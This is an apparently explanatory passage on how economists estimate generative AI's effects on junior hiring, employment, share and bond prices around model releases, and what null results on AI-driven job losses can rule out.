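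Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was down about 9 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment continued to rise. The fall in junior jobs was larger in the occupations most exposed to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger still find the fall when they compare juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, and allow junior and senior employment to change differently over time in each industry. A general slump in technology would therefore not explain it.

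As in the Copilot study, the change came through hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall in hiring as about 80 percent because they compare it with an average of 5.06 junior hires across all firms, most of them small. Adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so 4 fewer is closer to a 27 percent drop. The smaller figure also fits the employment result, since a net loss of about 3 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 after six quarters, or roughly 8 percent of the 225 or so juniors at a typical adopter.

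The timing is the weakest part of the evidence. More than half of the adopters posted their first advertisement for AI staff in 2024 or 2025, but the main comparison counts them as adopters throughout, and the fall in junior employment begins in early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected to automate the work soon. They also ran a staggered analysis that dates each firm's adoption from its first advertisement. In that analysis, junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after adoption and is 8 percent lower after eight quarters, with no decline beforehand. These results are hard to reconcile, because if later adopters had been cutting junior jobs since early 2023 in anticipation, the staggered analysis should show a decline before their adoption dates.

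Identifying adopters through job advertisements also favours firms that were recruiting heavily, since a firm with 500 vacancies is more likely to list an AI role than a firm with five. Heavy recruitment tends to slow afterwards, with or without AI. But an ordinary slowdown would probably also affect senior workers, and their numbers kept growing.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What counts as adoption | Comparison | Result for junior or young workers |
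|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Buying Copilot because of a scheduled review | Firms not yet reviewed | 45% fewer junior software engineers hired (1 to 85%) |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising for someone to build AI into the firm's work | Firms with no such advertisement | 9% fewer junior jobs after six quarters |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Employer encourages chatbot use | Workplaces without encouragement | Share of young workers within a third of a point of no change |
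| Baird and colleagues | Buying Copilot | No outside source of variation in adoption | More hiring, mostly entry-level |

The results of the two American studies that find losses are closer than they look from their headline numbers. A 27 percent fall in junior hiring is well inside the Copilot study's interval, and the 9 percent figure is a fall in the number of juniors employed, which lags behind a fall in hiring.

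The Danish and American results probably differ more because of what the studies compare than because of the countries. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot changes a workplace much less than recruiting specialists to rebuild its work around AI. In the Danish survey, 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, while fewer than 4 percent of the American firms advertised for such specialists. The Danish sample also includes teachers and office clerks, whereas the Copilot study covers only technical jobs, which coding tools affect most directly. The Danish estimate for software developers alone is also near zero, but its interval is wide. Hiring and firing are about as easy in Denmark as in the United States, so slow adjustment by Danish employers is an unlikely explanation.

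The Danish records end in December 2024 and the American ones in 2025, and coding tools improved considerably in between. None of these studies covers the period when tools that complete whole programming tasks became common.

The two Copilot studies examine the same product, partly with the same kind of data, but one finds slightly more hiring and the other much less. The most likely explanation is that growing firms more often choose to adopt Copilot. Comparing firms that happened to have an early review with firms that had a later one removes this bias, which is large enough to hide a real fall in hiring.

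These comparisons can't detect any cut that adopters and other firms made equally. If all employers recruited equally fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve, the difference between adopters and other firms would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would bias their estimates towards zero.

### Bans and outages

Outages can also be useful for comparison because their timing, unlike the timing of adoption, has nothing to do with users' plans. When a chatbot's servers fail for an afternoon, a researcher could compare how many support tickets or commits its regular users complete during those hours with the output of people who don't use it. The difference estimates how much work the tool does in the short run. The estimate may be too high because people can put off tasks until the service returns, or too low because they can switch to a rival chatbot.

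A one-day ChatGPT outage reveals almost nothing about the tool's effect on hiring, because firms don't recruit copywriters in response to it. A firm of 1,000 people that hires at the rate of the companies in the Copilot study takes on about one person per working day, and it agreed that person's contract weeks earlier.

A national ban lasts longer, as when Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in April 2023. But employers who expect a ban to end have little reason to hire people to do the tool's work, and many could not hire within four weeks anyway. Some users will also get around a block by connecting through another country. The effect of a short ban on paid work would be easiest to find among freelancers, whose clients can return within days. Demirci and colleagues already count job posts by week and country, so this comparison is possible in principle,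 but one country's posts in a narrow category might be too few to detect an effect.

Employer bans can last for years, long enough to affect staffing, but the reasons for a ban may also affect hiring. In Denmark, bans persist mainly among employers with sensitive data, such as those of financial advisers, and in work such as law where mistakes are serious. Only about 6 percent of workers in the exposed occupations reported a ban, so the comparison group is small, and those workers can still use a chatbot on their own phones. A more useful case would be a company that lifts its ban office by office, on dates set by something unrelated to staffing, such as the order in which a legal department completes its reviews. The researcher could then compare hiring in the offices that got access early with hiring in those still waiting.

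## What stock and bond prices show around releases

Hiring takes months to respond to a release, but share and bond prices respond within days. Investors pay for what they expect a company to earn, so its share price moves when a release changes those expectations. Because prices respond quickly, researchers can examine releases separately, even when they come only weeks apart. But the price measures investors' beliefs about future profits, not displacement. Investors can be wrong, and a company's profits can rise whether it employs more people or fewer.

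In finance, an event study measures the price change in a short window around an event, less the change that would have been normal for that share. On each day the abnormal return is

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\hat{\alpha}_i + \hat{\beta}_i R_{mt})$$

where $R_{it}$ is the return on share $i$ and $R_{mt}$ is the return on the whole market. The researcher estimates $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ from the months before the event. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market ($\alpha_i$ = 0). If it falls by 5 percent on a day when the market falls by 1 percent, its abnormal return is −3.8 percent. Adding up the daily figures gives the cumulative abnormal return.

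A short window around a release keeps out unrelated news but can miss a slow reaction. Prices also respond only to surprises, so a model that investors fully expected may not move them, even if it later displaces many people.

### Companies with exposed workforces

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, applied this method to ChatGPT's release. They scored occupations with Eloundou and colleagues' rubric, then averaged the scores across each company's employees, whose occupations they took from LinkedIn and other online profiles. A company with 60 percent programmers scoring 0.7 and 40 percent cleaners scoring 0 would score 0.42. The average among 2,518 listed American companies was 0.35. IBM and Intuit scored high, and Starbucks and Walmart scored low.

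From 30 November to 14 December 2022, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies returned 0.44 percent a day more than shares in the least exposed fifth, or almost 5 percent more over the two weeks. The two groups had not been diverging beforehand, and the gap did not close afterwards. The gap also appears within industries and remains without the information and professional services sectors, so investors were not simply buying companies that might sell AI.

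The two-week window also contained interest-rate news, opening on the day the Federal Reserve's chair signalled smaller rises and closing on the day of the next rise. Adjusting for the market removes the average effect of that news, but shares of companies with many office workers may have reacted more strongly than others. Gains around later releases are some evidence that the news does not fully explain the first gains. In the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), a conference talk, Schubert reported that exposed companies gained again when GPT-4 came out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by leading developers and also finds gains, but for a different group, companies whose shares had tended to rise when AI use grew quickly.

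### Lower labour costs or higher output

Suppose a company sells goods for 100, pays 60 in wages and 30 in other costs, and earns 10. If AI lets it make the same goods with a wage bill of 58, it earns 12. If it instead keeps all its staff, and its sales rise by 5 and its other costs by 3, it also earns 12. Its share price should rise by the same amount either way, but it pays for less work only in the first case.

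Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that lower labour costs explain the stock gains. After ChatGPT's release, occupations one standard deviation more exposed to generative AI had 8 percent fewer job advertisements and 0.6 percent lower hourly wages. The fall in advertisements was 66 percent larger where the exposure came entirely from core tasks, a difference that AI help with minor tasks would not explain. Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, notes that analysts raised earnings forecasts but not sales forecasts for exposed companies.

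That pattern fits cost-cutting, but output could also have risen, because a company that cuts its prices can sell more goods for the same revenue. The fall in job advertisements between early 2022 and August 2023 has the same rival explanations as the findings of other studies of that period, although Eisfeldt and colleagues still find it when they compare occupations within the same company.

Even if the whole gain came from lower wage costs, a 5 percent rise in the invented company's value would imply yearly savings of less than 1 percent of its wage bill. Suppose investors value the company at 20 times its yearly profit, or 200. A 5 percent rise adds 10, which is what they would pay for an extra 0.5 of profit a year.

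Jobs can be at risk even when a company's share price falls. In an earlier version of their paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) found that in real estate and rental, companies more exposed to AI lost value relative to less exposed ones. They suggest that new competitors using AI might displace the existing companies, so that shareholders and employees would both lose.

### Bond yields around 30 releases

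A share price depends on one company's profits, while the price of a government bond depends on how much investors value money in future years. A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it until the government repays it, and it falls when the bond's price rises. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around major releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

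On average, yields fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. For a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end, a fall of ten basis points raises the price by about 1 percent. Around the same dates, the S&P 500 share index and the chip maker Nvidia's shares mostly moved no more than they would around random dates.

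Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so windows of 30 trading days on either side overlap heavily. To separate them, Andrews and Farboodi estimate

$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{\tau} \sum_{j=-30}^{30} \alpha_j \, 1\{t = \tau + j\} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\Delta y_t$ is the change in the yield on day $t$ and $\tau$ runs over the release dates. A day that comes 5 days after one release and 10 days before another gets $\alpha_5 + \alpha_{-10}$. Adding up the $\alpha_j$ gives the total change over the window. The method assumes that every release moves yields in the same way, which is doubtful for a list that includes both GPT-4 and Grok 1.5.

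Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi point out that outside experts had early access to some models. But a few testers seem unlikely to have moved one of the world's largest markets, so the early fall is also a reason to suspect other causes.

### Tests for a small number of events

Ordinary standard errors are unreliable with only 30 events, so the researchers use a permutation test. They draw random dates, keeping the number in each year the same, and repeat the whole calculation 5,000 times to see how often random dates produce a yield change as extreme as the one around the actual releases. If 2.5 percent of the draws show a larger fall, the two-sided $p$-value is about 0.05. The test assumes that release dates are as good as random within a year. That assumption fails if one developer's release prompts another to hurry.

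The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the release dates fixed, including any clusters, and sliding the yield data past them by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It instead assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. Neighbouring shifts give nearly the same answer, so the 399 positions contain less information than 399 independent ones would, and the formula for the $p$-value allows for this. The test also needs 199 days of data after each release, which excludes eight of the 30 dates.

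Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases, which they counted as signs of faster progress, and later around 13. The table gives $p$-values corrected for testing 12 bond series at once.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
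|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 dates | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 dates | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Faster progress | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Faster progress | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower progress | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Slower progress | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence that bond yields fall within three weeks of a release is fairly good, and it comes from the releases that forecasters took as a sign of faster progress. The evidence that yields stay lower for six weeks is weaker. Releases can coincide with bigger news. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Dropping any one release date changes the results little, but they lose statistical significance when certain pairs or triples of dates are dropped.

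### Why yields might fall

Yields fell around releases, but simple theory predicts that they should rise, because people who expect AI to make them much richer, or fear that it will kill everyone, have less reason to save. In a standard model, the fall implies that each release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points, which Andrews and Farboodi concede may seem surprisingly large.

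Safe bond prices could rise around AI releases for several reasons. In a model by Caleb Maresca, AI enriches shareholders, while the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less, perhaps because their work loses value. Ricardo Caballero instead suggests that the gains go to wealthy people who save much of them, which raises demand for safe assets even if nobody loses a job. Faster growth might also make government debt safer, but the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear response.

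Only Maresca's explanation involves displacement, and the bond data can't distinguish it from Caballero's. Daniel Björkegren found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download, which counts slightly against Maresca's explanation. Those models can replace workers too, so fear of displacement should have lowered yields around their releases as well.

### The software sell-off of early 2026

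In January 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, a version of its coding tool for non-programmers, and soon added plug-ins for industries including law and finance. Shares in software, legal-services and financial-data companies fell sharply in the first week of February. On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a model that can coordinate teams of AI agents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, reported that shares in the data company FactSet then fell 10 percent and that S&P Global, Moody's and Nasdaq also fell sharply.

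Investors were selling companies whose products Claude might replace, so these falls are not a forecast of lost office jobs. If a bank cancels a data subscription because Claude can gather the figures, the data company loses revenue, but the bank may keep all its analysts. Gartner analysts did write that the new model showed how much knowledge work was "ripe for automation", though they called predictions of the death of business software premature. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that companies whose workers were exposed to AI gained value after ChatGPT's release, so the same news can raise the shares of firms that employ exposed workers and lower the shares of firms that sell them software.

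The causes of the fall are also hard to separate, because OpenAI released a new coding model on the same day as Opus 4.6, while the earlier sell-off was still under way. The 10 percent is a raw price change, not an abnormal return, so it includes any moves in the market and in similar shares that day.

Some analysts thought investors had overreacted. One told Semafor that large companies' security concerns would probably keep them from deploying such tools (*Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work*, 2026). *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found a different pattern in 31 companies around further news about AI agents on 24 February. Suppliers of older technology services hardly moved on average, while the financial companies that depend on such technology lost value. The paper suggests that investors were worried about the cost of reorganising, which could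 mean more work for some staff and less for others.

Competition between AI developers can also move prices. Shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI fell by 35.1 percent around the release of Kimi K3, a rival's model, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The paper notes that other news arrived in the same window, but the fall most likely happened because Zhipu had lost its lead, which has little to do with whether the model displaced workers.

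### Linking share prices to job advertisements

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, use share prices to measure exposure and then look for the effect in job advertisements. Their usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's use. They count the tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) in responses that end with the model calling an outside tool, for example to run code or edit a file. The weekly growth of this total is their measure of the spread of AI agents. For each company they estimate

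$$r_{i\tau} = \alpha_i + \beta_i F_\tau + \gamma_i r_{m\tau} + \varepsilon_{i\tau}$$

over 26 weeks, where $r_{i\tau}$ is the company's share return in week $\tau$ above the return on a safe investment, $F_\tau$ is the growth of agent use and $r_{m\tau}$ is the market's return. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the "agentic beta". It is high if the company's shares tend to beat what the market's movement predicts when agent use grows quickly. As a check, they show that companies with higher betas were more likely to mention AI agents in their official reports over the following six months.

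The release is Claude Code 2.0, which came out on 29 September 2025 together with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Borri and colleagues fix each company's beta three days earlier, so that reactions to the release can't affect it. They then compare each company's average monthly job advertisements after the release with its average for July to September, using Lightcast data for listed companies. Comparing companies that differ by one standard deviation in agentic beta, and adjusting for industry, company characteristics and a similar beta for AI use in general, they find:

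| | First six months | First nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated difference (100 × log points) | −4.15 | −3.88 |
| Advertisements at an average company | 2,006 | 3,010 |
| Fewer advertisements at the more exposed company | 82 | 114 |

The standard error at six months is about 1.9 points, so the data are consistent with anything from about 10 to 150 fewer advertisements. Advertisements for senior jobs hardly changed, while those for non-senior jobs fell by about 4.5 percent. Advertised wages did not fall.

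### What the 82 missing advertisements depend on

The estimate relies on parallel trends between companies with high and low betas. Borri and colleagues find no significant gap in any month before the release. However, the standard error for October 2025 alone is about 2.1 points. If earlier months were equally noisy, a gap of 4 points, about the size of the estimated effect, would not have been statistically significant.

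The beta may capture something other than AI. Agent use on OpenRouter rose two and a half times between April and May 2025 and then fell by almost half in June, so those months probably weigh heavily in an estimate based on 26 weeks. In April, American shares crashed and recovered after the government announced new tariffs. A company whose shares rebounded in May could have a high agentic beta because it depends on trade, and tariffs could then have slowed its hiring in the autumn. Controlling for industry helps, but companies in the same industry differ in how much they import.

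The drop in advertisements may also have come too early to be explained by use of Claude Code. Advertisements were already significantly lower after two months, when agents accounted for only 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, up from about 8.5 percent before the release. That share reached 54 percent in April 2026, after several newer models had come out. Companies may have cut advertisements in anticipation, but if so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of using Claude Code. Borri and colleagues also don't know which companies bought Claude Code, whereas Raymond and Dillon knew which companies bought Copilot. The estimates for later months also include the effects of every release since.

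The pattern across industries and occupations is harder to explain. A coding agent should reduce advertisements first in software and other exposed office work, but the estimated fall is close to zero for technology and telecom companies and largest in health care. Without the control for general AI use, the estimated fall is 2.8 percent in production and transport jobs and 2.3 percent in management and professional jobs. The estimates also don't differ consistently when occupations are ranked by the usual exposure scores. One possible explanation is that companies with high betas may have been growing more slowly for reasons that affected all their staff, including drivers. The difference between senior and other jobs fits displacement better, but Meng and Chen found that young workers also lost out in recessions long before generative AI.

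By contrast, the Dallas Fed finds that occupational exposure predicts job advertisements. Texas companies that had advertised for more exposed occupations before ChatGPT's release cut their advertisements by 5 to 6 percent by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026. The two results are compatible because Borri and colleagues measure changes from summer 2025. Most of the fall in Texas came before that September, so their baseline already includes it.

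In Borri and colleagues' data, advertisements rose by about 7 percent over nine months among the 25 percent of companies with the lowest betas and fell by about 1 percent among the 25 percent with the highest. Most of the gap therefore came from growth in the comparison group, the low-beta companies, as in Teutloff and colleagues' freelance data.

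## How long to wait and what a null result rules out

The event window, the period before and after a release over which a study compares outcomes, has to be long enough for the outcome to respond. Job advertisements and freelance contracts can respond within months. Borri and colleagues counted advertisements for up to nine months after Claude Code 2.0 came out, and Hui and colleagues' data stop five months after ChatGPT's release. Headcount changes only as firms adopt the tool and leave vacancies unfilled, so a study of headcount needs a longer window. In the ADP payrolls, Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw the shortfall in young people's exposed jobs grow from 15 to 19 percent between July 2025 and June 2026, more than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

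A researcher who finds no effect after six months can't tell whether the release had none or firms had yet to react. A longer window gives firms more time to react, but it also includes later releases and other shocks. Parallel trends have to hold through all of them, and a researcher who finds a gap after four years can't tell which release caused it.

### Hours worked with AI

Americans adopted generative AI faster than personal computers, which 20 percent of people used three years after their introduction, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*. But someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, so the share of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much work has changed.

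Hours are a better guide. The Real-Time Population Survey, described in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, asks a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 about their AI use every quarter. Employed people spent 4.1 percent of their work hours using generative AI in late 2024 and 6.3 percent in mid-2026. Over the same period, the time they reported saving rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent of all work hours, or from about 34 to 53 minutes in a 40-hour week.

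These savings are rough estimates. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used AI for their job in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. Respondents choose from a few ranges, the highest being more than four hours, and everyone who didn't use AI counts as saving nothing. The survey also asks its questions about work only of people who have jobs. If a company replaces a customer service agent with software, the agent's lost hours appear in neither figure.

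If every reported hour saved had become an hour of lost work, employment in mid-2026 would have been about 2 percent lower than otherwise. A loss of that size is hard to see in national statistics, and it could include much larger losses in narrow groups. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold 7.4 percent of the jobs in the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of those jobs were in the two most exposed quintiles. A 19 percent shortfall in those exposed jobs amounts to roughly 0.8 percent of all jobs in the sample.

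### The smallest effect a study would find

A study that tests at the 5 percent level reports an effect as significant when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the estimate below that threshold half the time, and the study would miss a real effect as often as it found one. To find the effect 80 percent of the time, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, because 80 percent of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

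$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

The best-known null result on AI and jobs comes from the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale that regularly updates its analysis. Its researchers first examined how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. As they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk. They found a stable labour market. In its 14 October 2026 edition, the Budget Lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

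The mix of occupations is a blunt measure. Coders hold about 3.7 percent of American jobs, so if a tenth of them left for other work, less than 0.4 percent of the workforce would have changed occupations.

Comparing exposed with less exposed occupations is more sensitive. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) re-estimates the Budget Lab's version of that comparison from the monthly household survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in the exposed occupations rose by 0.013 on the log scale relative to the others, with a 95 percent interval from −0.050 to 0.076. Dividing the interval's width, 0.126, by 3.92 gives a standard error of about 0.032. The smallest change the comparison would reliably detect is 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.090, which is a relative loss of about 9 percent.

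The minimum detectable effect of 9 percent is useful for planning a study, but readers of the finished study need the interval to see which losses the data rule out. Here the estimate happened to be slightly positive, so the interval rules out losses above about 5 percent, although the same design would often miss a true loss of 7 percent.

### Whether all the saved time could have become lost jobs

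To judge whether excluding losses above 5 percent is informative, a reader has to know how large a loss to expect. Meng and Chen's benchmark is the case in which all the time that workers report saving turns into lower employment, which they call full conversion. For each occupation $o$ they write

$$\Delta \log L_o = -q\,D\,u_o$$

where $L_o$ is employment and $u_o$ is the occupation's observed exposure, the score that combines feasibility ratings with Claude's usage logs. $D$ converts exposure into the share of work time that people spend with AI, and $q$ is the proportional fall in employment per unit of AI time. Under full conversion, $q$ equals the time saved per hour of AI use, which is 0.36 for the period of the Budget Lab comparison.

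In that comparison $D$ is 0.46, and the published figures imply that average exposure is about 0.28 higher in the exposed group than in the other. The share of work time spent with AI is therefore about 0.46 × 0.28, or 12.9 percentage points, higher in the exposed group. If each hour with AI saves 0.36 hours and all the saved time becomes lost work, employment in the exposed group should fall by about 0.36 × 12.9 = 4.6 percent relative to the other.

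The data exclude losses above 5 percent but not a loss of 4.6 percent. In terms of $q$, the upper bound is 0.39 and the benchmark is 0.36. If full conversion had happened, a study this noisy would have found a significant loss only about 30 percent of the time.

Meng and Chen repeat the exercise for two other comparisons. One follows a 2025 design by the economist Bharat Chandar and compares the top and bottom quarters of occupations by GPT-4 exposure rating, up to early 2025. The other uses the government's yearly employer survey to relate job growth in 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025 to observed exposure. The table's figures are in hundredths of a log point, which are close to percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the published numbers.

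| Comparison | Estimate (95% interval) | Loss the design would find 80% of the time | Loss under full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design | +1.3 (−5.0 to +7.6) | 9.0 | about 4.6 |
| Chandar design | +0.6 (−4.9 to +6.3) | 8.0 | about 3.8 |
| Employer survey, per standard deviation of exposure | −0.7 (−2.2 to +0.8) | 2.1 | 1.2 to 1.4 |

In every row, the interval includes full conversion, zero, and a modest gain in exposed jobs. Full conversion and the modest gain are both well below the size of effect the design could reliably detect. The loss could be larger than full conversion, because the survey behind the benchmark leaves out work that software now does without a worker.

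By contrast, the Danish comparison of workplaces is precise enough to set an upper limit. By Meng and Chen's rough conversion, at most about a third of the time saved could have become lost jobs for young workers.

### Assumptions behind the benchmark

The comparison of 0.39 with 0.36 depends most on the assumption that AI hours are proportional to exposure, so an occupation with twice the score spends twice as much time with AI. Meng and Chen checked this across 22 broad occupational groups and found that AI hours rose only 0.23 times as steeply as proportionality implies, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.56. If the same held for individual occupations, the exposed group would spend only about 3 percentage points more of its time with AI. Full conversion would then open a gap of about 1 percent, which is well within the interval for the gap. Group averages don't show how AI hours vary among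 occupations within a group, however. The interval would exclude full conversion only if AI hours rose at least 1.10 times as steeply as proportionality implies. That is inconsistent with the national total of AI hours, because occupations with zero exposure would then need negative AI hours.

The calculation assumes that employment in every occupation responds equally to an hour of AI use, although the payroll evidence suggests that junior jobs respond more. It also assumes that the mix of occupations within each group stays fixed, that displaced workers don't move from one group to the other, and that any other employment trends are unrelated to exposure. The AI hours come from employed adults aged 18 to 64, while the employment weights cover all ages and count jobs instead of hours. A placebo comparison for 2015 to 2019 gives +0.008, with an interval from −0.050 to 0.061. This is some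 reassurance about trends, but the interval is about as wide as the one for the ChatGPT years, so it doesn't rule out a sizeable drift either.

The number of bootstrap draws can change what a null result rules out. Meng and Chen calculate their intervals by drawing random samples from the groups of occupations many times and repeating the estimate for each draw. The most extreme 2.5 percent of estimates on either side determine the interval's ends. An earlier version of the paper used 499 draws, so about a dozen determined each end. In that version, the upper bound fell below the benchmark when they removed a 2015–2019 trend from the data, so the null result seemed to exclude full conversion. With 1,996,000 draws the bound is 0.38, which is above the benchmark, so the result no longer excludes full conversion.

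More draws remove only simulation error. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they chose which occupations to include, and how to map and weight them, after seeing the results. A different cut-off date for including occupations moves the central estimate from 0.013 to 0.008, and starting the trend in 2017 moves the bound from 0.39 to 0.37. Since choices this small change the bound by almost as much as its distance from the benchmark of 0.36, the two are better read as about equal than as a near miss. These data still can't distinguish no displacement from the loss of all the time that workers report saving.

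### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic looked at unemployment because an unemployed person wants a job and can't find one, while a fall in advertisements for one role may accompany a rise in another. Using the same household survey, they compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 percent with none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has changed little since ChatGPT's release, and not by a statistically significant amount.

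They estimate that their comparison would detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. That is enough to detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubles from 3 to 6 percent. It is much too coarse to detect slow attrition, because about 45 percent of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, either by finding a job or by giving up the search. Suppose exposed occupations steadily lose 10 percent of their jobs over 39 months, and everyone who loses one becomes unemployed. About 0.26 percent of the group enters unemployment each month, and the unemployment rate settles about 0.26 ÷ 0.45, or 0.6 points, higher. That rise is below the one-point threshold, so the study would probably not detect the job losses.

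Many job losses never show up in unemployment. Meng and Chen calculate that for every 100 jobs lost, only about 3 people are unemployed at a typical moment in the period, so a one-point rise would correspond to a loss of about 36 percent of the jobs. They estimate that the gap changed by +0.21 points up to January 2026, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.58. The upper end would correspond to a loss of about 21 percent of jobs. This crude conversion assumes that the rate of job loss is constant and that nobody returns to unemployment after leaving it, but it explains how unemployment could stay flat while employment in exposed work fell.

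Displacement through reduced hiring is even harder to detect this way, because a graduate who has never worked has no previous occupation for the survey to record. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. After ChatGPT's release, the rate at which these young people started jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed occupations, a drop that is barely statistically significant. The rate did not fall in this way among older workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise reports that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of rising unemployment.

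Two studies of new graduates show how much a result can depend on the outcome measured. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. The increase was still not significant when the study counted people who want a job but aren't looking for one, which adds nearly two percentage points to the rate. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that among new graduates with the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because these graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

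Both can be right. A graduate who wanted a software job but took one in a shop counts as employed, so her lower pay doesn't affect the unemployment rate. Averaging over all graduates also dilutes a loss that falls on a few majors. If one graduate in five had an exposed major and employment fell by five percentage points in that group alone, the average would fall by one point.

### What waiting can and cannot fix

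Suppose a release lowers exposed employment by another 0.5 points each quarter, and unrelated shocks randomly move the gap up or down by about 1 point a quarter. The effect grows in proportion to time, but the shocks partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of time.

| Time since the release | Effect so far | Typical size of random shocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
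| 4 years | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 8 years | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

A researcher would have to wait eight years for an 80 percent chance of finding this effect. Waiting would not remove the bias from a steady drift. If exposed work was also losing 0.5 points a quarter for some other reason, the estimate would be twice the true effect after both one year and eight.

The same reasoning gives a rough date for when the Budget Lab comparison could reliably detect a loss. The loss under full conversion would have to roughly double, from 4.6 to 9 percent, which would require reported time savings of nearly 4 percent of work hours. Those savings have been rising by about half a point a year, so at that pace it would take about three more years from mid-2026. The wait would be shorter if adoption sped up and longer if only half the saved time became lost work. Adding respondents would help only somewhat, because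 much of the noise comes from occupations growing at different rates for reasons unrelated to AI, and the number of occupations is limited.

A dataset can also be older than its date suggests. The employer survey's May 2025 figures combine answers from six dates over three years. Meng and Chen put AI's share of work hours at zero on the first two dates and at 3.0, 3.2, 4.1 and 4.9 percent on the other four. The average is 2.5 percent, about half the May 2025 level. A researcher who compared the survey's figures with AI use in that month would therefore expect about twice the effect the data could contain.

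Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs regards the missing layoffs as delayed and expects a market with little hiring and little firing to last one more year. That may be right, but null results can't disprove a forecast if its date is moved back after each one. Fairlie and Wu argue that 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough to affect recent graduates, so their null result is stronger evidence against such an effect than one from 2023 would be.

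### Reporting a null result

A study that reports a null result should also give the largest loss of work that its data can't rule out and the loss expected from measured AI use. If the first is larger than the second, the study is inconclusive, however close to zero its estimate is. The researcher should fix the event window and the smallest loss that matters before looking at the outcome data, just as the tolerance in an equivalence test is set in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a machine-learning paper, explains that a margin calculated afterwards shows which effects the data exclude but can't establish that the remaining ones are negligible.

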